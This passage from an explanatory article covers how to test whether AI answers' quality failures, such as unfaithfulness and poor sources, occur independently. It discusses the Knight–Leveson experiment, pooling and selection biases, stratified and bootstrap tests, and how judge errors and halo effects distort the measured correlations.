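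A shared mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for joint failure. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also report, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many joint failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, because certain inputs triggered both faults. Quality dimensions more closely resemble this second pattern, since an unfaithful sentence and a poor source are different faults that the same question can trigger.

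### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students. They argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that they found no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults rather than inputs on which programs fail together. A later NASA-led project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, ran that test on 20 programs and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected independence.

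The critics also called the 200 tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs beforehand, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was far below the 0.27 in one of the UCLA experiments. They conceded that the inputs in the UCLA experiment may have been unusually difficult, but the low failure rate still counts against the idea that careless programming explains the result.

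Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted any failures on the same input, even though a voting system gives a wrong output only if a majority of programs make the same mistake. They replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it can't do its job. Their definition of failure is the right one for testing independence, whatever a voting system does with the outputs.

The reply is weakest on the objection about scale. The programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson point out that the rival UCLA experiment also used students and short programs, and that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had less room to differ. This answers the comparison with UCLA, but it doesn't show that large professional programs behave the same way. The original paper limits its conclusion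 to the one problem the students programmed.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

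Using different languages did little to spread the failures across different inputs. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all the programs, there were only 429 inputs on which at least two failed, so at least 416 of these must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. This is strong evidence that the inputs were the shared cause. However, all the programs in both experiments came from the same specification, so the experiments don't show how much a different problem would change the result.

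### From separate programs to dimensions of one answer

The formula needs only a set of questions and two failure probabilities that vary from question to question, so it applies to quality dimensions as well as to programs. Littlewood and Miller's version is the better match because what makes a question risky for faithfulness may differ from what makes it risky for fit, so the covariance may not be positive. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* applies the theory to several methods of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to this case, and reports that many of the earlier results have counterparts there.

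Language models can make errors that are independent given the question but share a cause that varies between questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. Once the average error for each question was subtracted, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But the average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.827, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. The study compares models on one kind of error, not dimensions of one answer, so it supports the formula's structure more than any particular effect size.

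The difficulty of an input is also easier to estimate for AI systems than it was for the programs of the 1980s. A program that fails on an input normally fails on it every time, so estimating the input's difficulty requires many separately written programs, which Littlewood and colleagues considered unrealistic for a new project. An evaluator can ask an AI system the same question repeatedly and count how often each dimension fails.

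In a two-program safety system, one success can be enough, so positive dependence between the programs' failures always makes the system less reliable. For AI answers, the effect of positive dependence is mixed, because more answers have several faults at once but more also have none.

The analogy is weakest on conditional independence. The students' programs ran separately, so a failure in one could not cause a failure in another. An AI answer comes from a single process, in which the system usually finds its sources before it writes, so bad sources can affect the writing. Bishop and colleagues warn that their results depend on failures being independent within each type of input, and that their worst-case estimates are too optimistic otherwise.

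### A shared cause or a cascade

A shared cause, such as a hard question, raises the chance of each failure separately. In a cascade, one failure leads to another. For example, a system might find only a vague blog post and then invent the details the post lacks, so the poor source helps cause the unfaithful answer.

Both mechanisms can produce the same joint table. In the hard-question example, each dimension fails on 12.5% of answers and two fail together on 6.6%. Alternatively, all questions could be equally hard, with 12.5% of answers having a poor source for random reasons. If 53% of those answers are unfaithful, compared with 6.7% of answers with adequate sources, the marginal and joint rates are the same as before, and so is every statistic computed from the two-by-two table, including the odds ratio and phi.

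To tell the mechanisms apart, an evaluator needs other information. One method is to generate two separate answers to each question and check whether a poor source in one goes with unfaithfulness in the other. A difficult question affects both answers, but a cascade stays within one. A more direct method is to replace every poor source with a good one before the system writes, leaving the questions unchanged. The two constructed cases would give these results:

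| Measurement | Hard questions | Cascade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor source and unfaithfulness in the same answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Poor source in one answer, unfaithfulness in the other | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Unfaithful answers after replacing every poor source | 12.5% | 6.7% |

As the last row shows, better sources prevent nearly half of the unfaithful answers in the cascade, but none if hard questions are the cause. In that case, the team has to deal with whatever makes those questions hard.

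Real systems may have both mechanisms. The joint failure rate is then

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(*a*, *b*) + the average covariance within questions.

The last term is the average, over all questions, of the actual chance of both failures minus *ab*. The joint rate within one answer includes this term, but the rate across two separate answers to the same question doesn't, so the difference between the two rates equals the term. In the table, that difference is zero for hard questions and about 5 percentage points for the cascade.

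A positive difference still doesn't prove a cascade. A temporary fault, such as a search that times out on one attempt, could damage both dimensions of one answer and leave the other answer unaffected. The fault would then be a shared cause specific to that answer rather than to the question. Replacing the sources is a better test, as long as it changes nothing else that could affect faithfulness.

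### Stricter thresholds

The joint-to-expected ratio also depends on where the evaluator sets the failure threshold. Suppose graders apply three rules to the same answers, and one question in ten is again hard. The failure chances are the same for both dimensions:

| What counts as a failure | Hard questions | Easy questions | Marginal rate | Joint rate | Joint-to-expected ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
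| Only gross errors | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 6.7 | 13.6 |
| Gross and moderate errors | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Any error | 95% | 30% | 36.5% | 17.1% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Under the strictest rule, the ratio falls from 4.2 to 1.3, although the answers haven't changed. This is partly because the ratio can't exceed 2.7 when the marginal rate is 36.5%. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but it also falls sharply. Another reason is that the rule counts many small errors on easy questions, which makes the two kinds of question more alike.

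A stricter grading rule can also raise the ratio. If gross errors were random slips that affected 5% of answers to every question, the ratio for gross errors would be 1. If moderate errors occurred only on hard questions and raised the failure rate on those questions to 80%, counting both kinds of error would raise the ratio to 4.2. An evaluator who has kept the original grades can recalculate the ratio at several thresholds without regrading. If the dimensions appear independent at only one threshold, that may be a result of the grading rule.

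## How pooled, grouped and selected data mislead

The tests so far treat each answer as a separate draw from one population. Real evaluations often combine several models, take many citations from one answer, or examine only answers already known to be bad. Pooling models or selecting bad answers can reverse the apparent correlation between two failures, while grouping citations by answer mostly makes weak evidence look strong.

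### Pooling models with different failure rates

Suppose two models write 1,000 answers each. The weaker model produces 400 unfaithful answers and 400 with poor sources, and the stronger model produces 100 of each. If the failures are independent within each model, they coincide in 160 of the weaker model's answers and 10 of the stronger model's, or 170 in total. But an evaluator who pools the data sees 500 failures on each dimension among 2,000 answers, and would expect only 125 joint failures under independence. The chi-square statistic is 28.8, which looks like strong evidence of dependence.

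The excess is real but comes entirely from the difference between the models. The covariance formula applies with models in place of questions. Pooling questions from different subjects can also produce an excess if, for example, medical questions have higher failure rates than other questions on both dimensions.

Pooling can also reverse an association. In this example, each model is weak on a different dimension:

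| | Answers | Unfaithful | Poor source | Both | Expected if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2.35 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 50 | 400 | 30 | 20 | 2.35 |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 450 | 450 | 60 | 101 | 0.46 |

Joint failures are 50% more common than expected under independence within each model, but 41% less common than expected in the pooled data. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the unfaithful answers come from Model A, which rarely cites poor sources. A significance test would not reveal the problem, since the pooled association is statistically significant (chi-square = 28.0).

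Pooling can even hide the strongest possible link. If all 50 of Model A's poorly sourced answers were unfaithful, and all 50 of Model B's unfaithful answers were poorly sourced, the pooled data would contain 100 joint failures, almost exactly the number expected if the two failures were independent.

The pooled joint failure rate is still the right figure for someone who receives answers from this mix of models and wants to know what share have both faults. It can't show whether one fault makes the other more likely in a particular model's answers, and it changes whenever the mix changes.

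### Stratified tests

The remedy is to make a separate two-by-two table for each model, or for each combination of model and subject. These groups are called strata. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test then combines the evidence without pooling the counts:

1. In each stratum, subtract the expected number of joint failures (E) from the observed number (O).
2. Calculate the variance of that difference, V, by multiplying the table's two row totals and two column totals together and dividing by n²(n − 1), where n is the number of answers in the stratum.
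3. Add up the differences and the variances across strata, and calculate

χ² = (Σ(O − E))²/ΣV.

In the table above, each model has 10 more joint failures than expected, with a variance of 11.4. Summing over the two models gives a chi-square of 20²/22.8 = 17.5, which is well above the usual threshold of 3.84 and is strong evidence of a positive link. In the first example, where the failures were independent within each model, the statistic is zero.

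Because the test adds up the differences across strata, associations in opposite directions can cancel out, so an evaluator should also report each stratum's odds ratio. A log-linear test for a three-way interaction, with the AI model as the third variable, can check whether the odds ratios differ by more than chance.

To adapt the permutation test, the evaluator shuffles the source-quality grades separately within each model's answers. For Models A and B, the shuffled data would contain 40 joint failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the observed 60 would be very unlikely by chance. Shuffling all 2,000 answers together would give an average of 101 and lead to the opposite conclusion.

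If ten models answer the same questions, the ten answers to each question can form a stratum, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. A question provides no information about whether two dimensions fail independently if all ten answers pass, or all ten fail, on one of them. These strata again mix different models, so the evaluator still has to account for differences between models.

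### Correlations between model averages

A leaderboard may show that models with more unfaithful answers also cite poor sources more often. This correlation between model averages doesn't show that the two failures occur in the same answers.

Suppose four models fail on one quality dimension in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their answers, and each model fails at the same rate on a second dimension. The correlation between the four models' failure rates on the two dimensions is exactly 1. If the failures are independent within each model, the correlation within each model is 0, and phi for the pooled answers is 0.07 when each model supplies the same number of answers. All three figures are correct, but only the within-model correlation measures whether the two kinds of failure are related in one model's answers.

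Failures on two quality dimensions can also be negatively correlated across models but positively correlated within each one. This happens with models A and B, whose average failure rates on the two dimensions have a perfect negative correlation. Measuring joint failure rates therefore requires grades for individual answers, however many models a leaderboard includes.

### A test with eight classifiers

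Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, measured how much correlation can come from pooling prompts. They asked eight language-model classifiers to judge whether responses to users were unsafe, and queried each classifier 100 times on each of 20 prompts. They then calculated phi for every pair of classifiers in two ways:

- **Within a prompt:** They calculated phi across the 100 calls for each prompt, then averaged it over the prompts on which both classifiers' answers varied. The results were between −0.10 and 0.15.
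- **Across prompts:** They pooled all 2,000 calls. The correlations reached 0.69.

They also calculated the total correlation of all eight classifiers for each prompt and compared it with the results of shuffling each classifier's calls separately. At the 5% level, they rejected independence for one prompt in 20, the number expected by chance.

These are correlations between answers, not errors. Two accurate classifiers would agree across prompts because some responses are unsafe and others aren't. Khalaf and colleagues attribute the correlation to the shared difficulty of each prompt, but differences in the correct answer probably explain part of it. The tests within prompts could also miss weak dependence, because each prompt had only 100 calls and eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations.

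The result is relevant to quality dimensions because it shows that pooling can make nearly independent outcomes strongly correlated. But the classifiers ran separately, like the students' programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment, so the result doesn't show that two failures in one answer are independent given the question. An evaluator could test that by generating many answers to each question and calculating phi for the two failures within each question.

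### Adjusting for difficulty

Repeating every question 100 times is expensive. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from other models' results. They test whether two models fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain:

1. For each question, they calculate the share of the other models that fail. They leave out the two models under test so that those models' own failures can't affect the difficulty score.
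2. For each model, they fit a logistic regression, a curve that gives the chance of failure at each level of difficulty.
3. They multiply the two models' fitted chances to get the expected chance of joint failure on each question. The difference between the actual outcome (1 for a joint failure and 0 otherwise) and this expected chance is the question's residual.
4. They weight each residual by how easy the question is, then average the results to get the Behavioral Entanglement Index.
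5. They simulate both models' failures independently, using the fitted chances, and count how often the simulated index is at least as high as the real one.

They applied the method to 18 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, and controlled the false discovery rate across pairs of models. The highest index, 0.0525, was for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, two closely related models. The next highest, 0.0398, was for Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 110B, which come from different developers.

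Without the weights, an index of 0.05 would mean five more joint failures per 100 questions than difficulty explains. The weights emphasize easy questions, on which two competent models should rarely fail together. Kuai and colleagues compared the index with how far a judge model approved wrong answers from particular models. The weights raised the rank correlation from 0.289 to 0.508 on law and business questions and from 0.032 to 0.441 on a mathematics test. An evaluator who wants to know how many joint failures remain unexplained should report the unweighted figure.

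The same approach could work for two quality dimensions if several models answer the same questions:

1. For each answer, calculate two difficulty scores from the other models' answers to that question: the share that are unfaithful and the share with poor sources.
2. For each model, fit one regression for unfaithfulness and one for poor sources, using both scores as predictors.
3. Multiply the two fitted chances for each answer, then add up the products to get the expected number of joint failures.
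4. Simulate the two failures independently and compare the simulated joint counts with the observed one.

In the earlier example where one question in ten is hard, the marginal rates predict about 16 joint failures in 1,000 answers. Adjusting for difficulty would raise the prediction to about 66, which matches the actual number, so difficulty would explain the whole excess. If an evaluator instead found 90 joint failures, the additional 24 might come from a cascade.

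The adjustment depends on accurate difficulty scores. With ten models, each score comes from only nine other answers, and noise in the scores leaves some of the effect of difficulty in the residuals, which can make independent failures look linked. The method also multiplies the two fitted chances of failure, so errors in them carry into the expected joint rate. If both chances are really 24% but the regressions give 20%, the expected joint rate is 4.0% instead of 5.8%.

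The method can also remove too much, because it counts any blind spot that every model shares as difficulty. The adjusted excess therefore measures only the dependence beyond what other models' failures predict, and it should appear alongside the unadjusted joint-to-expected ratio.

### Many citations, little separate evidence

Citations in one answer often share a question, a search and a writing process. Ten citations from one answer therefore usually provide less evidence than ten citations from different answers. The design effect measures how much this raises the variance of an estimated rate:

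design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar items in the same group are. The items in a group count as separate evidence if ρ is 0 and as a single item if ρ is 1.

Suppose an evaluator grades ten citations from each of 100 answers and finds that 20% are unfaithful. If ρ, the correlation between failures in the same answer, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 citations provide as much information about the failure rate as 357 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval is 15.9% to 24.1%, compared with 17.5% to 22.5% if the evaluator ignores the grouping.

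*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors on three benchmarks with and without a correction for grouping. The last column below gives estimates of ρ from those results, assuming equal group sizes within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What each group shares | Average group size | Corrected error ÷ uncorrected error | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
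| MGSM | A mathematics problem in several languages | 10.0 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

Even a small ρ produces a large design effect when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to comparisons between top models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of 9.6.

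A test of dependence uses a different ρ from an estimate of a failure rate. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.3 for unfaithfulness and 0.3 for poor sources, but an answer's risk on one dimension is unrelated to its risk on the other. The relevant ρ is the product of the two correlations, 0.09, and with ten citations per answer the design effect is 1.81. An ordinary chi-square test would give a false positive in about 15% of samples instead of 5%. As a rough correction, the evaluator can divide chi-square by the design effect, so a result of 6.0 would become 3.3 and no longer be significant.

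### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap avoids having to estimate ρ. It repeatedly resamples whole groups to measure how much a result varies:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer and citation belonging to each drawn question.
3. Recalculate the marginal rates, the joint failure rate and the joint-to-expected ratio.
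4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the confidence interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but makes an exception for complicated estimators. The joint-to-expected ratio falls under that exception because its three rates are all estimated from the same data. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, warns that resampling individual observations instead of whole groups understates the uncertainty.

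The evaluator also has to decide how broad the groups should be. All answers to the same question belong together, whether they come from different models or from repeated runs of one model. Questions written from the same template may need to be grouped too. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to safety facts presented in different ways, first bootstraps its correlations by resampling matched pairs of cases. It then repeats the bootstrap for its main estimates, resampling 43 template families instead, to check whether similarities between cases affect the results.

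*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models with misleading context, avoids both pooling and grouping errors. It calculates every rate separately for each of six models and averages the results with equal weight. Its bootstrap resamples groups of questions that share a source and uses the same draws for every model, so comparisons between models remain paired.

Some evaluators also resample items within each group. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), this hierarchical bootstrap is more conservative than keeping each group whole. Neither version fully handles data with two overlapping kinds of group. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes this limitation in its own data, where 53 "runners" share some cases. Its bootstrap accounts for similarities within each runner's results, the main source of dependence, but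 does not fully account for the shared cases.

### Mixed models and current guidance

A mixed model estimates group effects instead of only correcting for them. An evaluator could fit a logistic model with separate question effects for faithfulness and source quality. The correlation between these effects shows whether questions that are more likely to produce failures on one dimension are also more likely to produce them on the other. If each question has several answers, the model can also include a term for failures that occur together in the same answer.

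Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends including effects for both individual questions and the groups they belong to. In a comparison of six language models on 1,497 questions, adding question effects to a statistical model with only subject effects reduced the standard error for differences between language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130, because all six had answered the same questions. Accounting for groups can therefore make a comparison more precise, although it usually makes an estimate for one language model less precise.

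Mixed models can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that when pass-or-fail data were only weakly clustered, software could estimate the group variation as zero, and the model then behaved as if there were no groups. In the final simulations, which calculated the correction directly, ignoring groups made the standard error too small by average factors of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in three settings. An evaluator who gets an estimate of zero should check it with a cluster bootstrap.

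*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) is a report on mixed models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider error bars because they include the uncertainty from choosing the questions. A general claim that quality dimensions fail independently concerns the wider population, so the error bars on the estimates behind it should include that uncertainty too.

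NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives an example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One involved answering questions about simple tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Equal averages can therefore hide different patterns of difficulty. Shared difficulty could raise the joint failure rate more in data like the table questions.

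### Looking only at failures

Studying only failed answers may seem efficient, but it changes the relationship between the failures. Of the 1,000 constructed answers, 390 have at least one fault. The table below leaves out the other 610:

| | Poor source | Adequate source | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Faithful | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| **Total** | 250 | 140 | 390 |

If failures were independent, we would expect 50 joint failures among all 1,000 answers. There are 90, and the odds ratio is 3.27. Among only the 390 failed answers, we would expect 200 × 250/390 = 128 joint failures, so the same 90 are fewer than expected. The odds ratio falls to 0.15, making a positive association look strongly negative.

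This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946. The table includes a faithful answer only if it has some other fault, usually a poor source. As a result, 84% of the faithful answers in the table have poor sources, compared with 45% of the unfaithful ones. If the evaluator had graded only these two dimensions, every faithful answer in the table would have a poor source, and the odds ratio would be zero whatever the true relationship.

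For two dimensions, restricting the data to failed answers multiplies the joint-to-expected ratio by the any-failure rate, which is 39% here. For three dimensions, the multiplier is the square of that rate.

| Dimensions that fail together | Ratio among all 1,000 answers | Ratio among the 390 failed answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 2.50 | 0.98 |
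| Source quality and query fit | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| All three | 6.00 | 0.91 |

An evaluator who knows the any-failure rate can recover the original ratio without further grading by dividing 0.70 by 0.39, which gives 1.8. This works only if the data include every failed answer or a random sample of them.

If a team reviews only answers that users complained about, it may overestimate the joint failure rate, because users may be more likely to complain about answers with several faults. If the team knows each answer's chance of selection, it can correct for this by weighting the answer by the inverse of that chance. An answer with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten answers. Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection, so the team should also grade a random sample of answers that drew no complaints.

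Stratification can cause the same problem. Separating answers by model is usually safe because the model is chosen before the failures occur. Separating them by overall score or user satisfaction is risky because both depend on the failures, which makes each stratum a selected sample.

### Co-occurring errors in ToolMATH

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied joint errors only among failed attempts. Their benchmark tests whether models can solve mathematics problems by calling small programs, or tools. Some tests provide the tools the model needs, some add irrelevant tools, and some provide only irrelevant ones. Annotators labelled failed attempts using nine types of error, including bad plans, wrong choices of tool and incorrect reasoning, and could give one attempt several labels.

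For each pair of errors, Choi and colleagues calculated the share of failed attempts with one error that also had the other. With Llama 3 8B, choosing the wrong tool was a relatively isolated error when only the right tools were available. When only irrelevant tools were available, it occurred with nearly every other type of error. The researchers suggest that removing the right tools turns a local mistake into part of a broader breakdown.

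However, these shares can rise simply because an error becomes more common. Suppose the model chose the wrong tool in 30% of failed attempts when it had the right tools, and in 90% when it didn't. Even if this error were independent of all the others, it would appear in 30% of the failed attempts with any other error in the first case and 90% in the second. Separating dependence from frequency requires dividing each share by the error's overall rate among the failed attempts.

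Looking only at failed attempts also complicates comparisons between models. With both right and irrelevant tools available, Llama 3 8B failed on 85.4% of problems and GPT-4o mini on 44.7%. If successful attempts contained no errors, two errors that were independent across all attempts would have a joint-to-expected ratio of about 0.85 among Llama's failures and 0.45 among GPT-4o mini's. The weaker model's errors would therefore appear more closely linked, even though the errors were independent in both models. The true effect may differ because an attempt can contain an error and still reach the right answer.

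The figures also have no error bars. The published counts of error types come from 100 failed attempts per model. If the co-occurrence figures use samples of the same size, an error type found in ten attempts provides only ten cases for estimating how often other errors occur with it. A share of 50% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%.

Choi and colleagues describe the results as diagnostic associations, not evidence of causes. The figures can show which errors an engineer is likely to find together in a failed attempt. To test whether one error makes another more likely, researchers would also need to label a random sample of successful attempts.

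## When the grader creates or hides the correlation

Every test so far uses grades rather than the failures themselves. A judge's mistakes can make two strongly linked dimensions look nearly independent, or make independent dimensions look as if they almost always fail together. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the judge tends to misgrade both dimensions in the same answers.

Two rates describe a judge's accuracy on one dimension. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge marks as failures, and specificity is the share of true passes that it marks as passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that connects them to the observed failure rate:

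observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The term in the first brackets is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades carry no information. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, J is 0.7, and a true failure rate of 20% is measured as 24%.

### Independent grading errors weaken the correlation

Suppose the chance of a wrong faithfulness grade depends only on whether the answer is really unfaithful, and the chance of a wrong source grade depends only on whether the source is really poor. Suppose also that the two kinds of mistake are otherwise unrelated. A real failure then raises the chance of a failing grade by J on its own dimension and has no effect on the other grade. The only link between the two grades is the link between the real failures, so

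observed covariance = J for faithfulness × J for source quality × true covariance.

If J is 0.7 on both dimensions, 49% of the covariance remains. The table shows the average effect such a judge would have on the constructed data.

| | True failures | Judge's grades |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful | 200 | 240 |
| Poor source | 250 | 275 |
| Both | 90 | 86 |
| Both, expected if independent | 50 | 66 |
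| Joint-to-expected ratio | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Odds ratio | 3.27 | 1.67 |
| Phi | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Chi-square | 53.3 | 10.6 |

The judge's count of joint failures is nearly right only because its false alarms roughly offset the joint failures it misses. The drop in chi-square means an evaluator would need about five times as many answers to find equally strong evidence of dependence. For all three dimensions, the joint-to-expected ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.2.

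False alarms distort the ratio more than missed failures do. If specificity is perfect, missed failures don't change the ratio, because a judge that finds 80% of the failures on each dimension reduces the observed and expected joint rates by the same factor. False alarms add failures that are unrelated to each other, and when real failures are rare, the false alarms soon outnumber them. Suppose two dimensions each fail on the same 2% of answers, so the true ratio is 50. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the ratio computed from the grades would be about 1.7.

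*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives the same factor for a difference between two groups and finds that low specificity dilutes that difference most when the true rate is small. This dilution can produce a false pass in an equivalence test. At the marginal rates in the constructed data, a true odds ratio of 1.5 would appear as about 1.19 in this judge's grades. An evaluator with enough answers would conclude that the odds ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25 and call the dimensions approximately independent.

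### Shared grading errors create a correlation

Suppose that three dimensions fail independently, each on 5% of answers. The judge finds every real failure, but it also marks all three dimensions as failed on a random 5% of answers, perhaps because the cited page did not load. The observed failure rate on each dimension is then 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%. Multiplying the three observed rates predicts a triple failure rate of 0.093%, but the observed rate is 5.01%, about 54 times as high. In 1,000 answers, the judge would report about 50 triple failures, while the expected number of real ones is 0.125.

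The covariance formula therefore needs a second term:

observed covariance = J for faithfulness × J for source quality × true covariance + average covariance of the grading errors.

In this example the first term is zero and the second accounts for everything.

A judge can also hide a real correlation if it tends to overlook one fault when another is present, as a single-label taxonomy does by design. Suppose a judge grades faithfulness perfectly but misses the poor source in 50 of the 90 constructed answers with both faults. It then records 200 unfaithful answers, 200 poor sources and 40 answers with both, which is the number expected under independence. The judge still finds 80% of the poor sources and never marks a good source as poor. If the same 50 misses were spread evenly over all 250 poor sources, the ratio would stay at 1.8. Neither version of the formula covers this case, because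 the error rate on one dimension depends on the true result on the other.

### The halo effect in human raters and essay judges

The best-known shared grading error is the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences grades that should be separate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too highly correlated to be separate judgments.

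Halo is hard to measure because some of the correlation between scores is real. A student who organizes an essay well probably also writes better sentences. Measuring halo therefore requires estimating each essay's quality and checking how much correlation remains after accounting for it.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) used this approach in a pre-registered audit. Twelve language models each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on five competencies, giving all five scores in one call. A statistical model then estimated the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency. The audit measured residual halo, which is the average correlation between a judge's five scores after subtracting the statistical model's predictions. Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

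If a correlation of that size appeared as a phi of 0.264 between two otherwise independent dimensions with failure rates of 20% and 25%, the joint failure rate would be 9.6% instead of 5%, an excess as large as the one in the constructed data. The effect on actual grades would probably be smaller, because residual halo concerns only the part of each score that the model leaves unexplained.

Whether the judges have more halo than people is unresolved. The planned comparison used trained raters of two sets of English essays, whose residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 set in advance. But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score the English essays too and put everyone into one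 statistical model for each set. This reversed the result:

| | Judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human scores were the same in both analyses, but their halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59. This is probably because the statistical model subtracts an estimate of each essay's quality, which depends on whose scores are included. With only the two people's scores, the estimate absorbs much of their general impression of the essay. With eleven judges added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' scores, so if a person likes an essay more than the judges do, the difference remains in all of that person's scores and counts as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the people, just as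 the first may have been unfair to the judges. Halo figures from different studies are not comparable unless both the essays and the statistical model match.

### Do judges keep criteria apart?

Early evidence suggested that LLM graders did not keep quality criteria separate. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most correlations between its four scores were significantly higher than those between human scores for the same criteria. Its scores on one criterion sometimes matched human scores on a different criterion better than human scores on the same one. Some of its written explanations of fluency scores also referred to other criteria.

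High correlations between scores could come from the summaries themselves rather than the grader, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They designed 18 ways to damage a text, such as adding spelling mistakes, swapping sentences or negating a fact. Each was intended to affect one aspect of quality and any broader aspect that includes it. Scores for unrelated aspects should not have changed, but some of GPT-4's did, so it confused criteria here too. The models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current judges, but the method is still useful. An evaluator could take answers that pass every criterion, alter one claim in each so that it no longer matches its source, and check whether the source-quality grade also falls.

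Later studies examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which judges compare each answer with a baseline model's. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that explain many observed ones. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on a single "quality" factor, with weights of about 0.8. Those for safety and conciseness hardly depended on it, so the judge merged some criteria but not others.

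Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, reported a more extreme result on the same benchmark. Averaged over four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of the five criteria exceeded 0.93, even though the judges had instructions not to mix criteria. The paper calls this factor collapse. Part of the correlation may come from the design, since a poor baseline answer would raise every score of the answer being compared with it. Answers that are good on one criterion may also be good on others.

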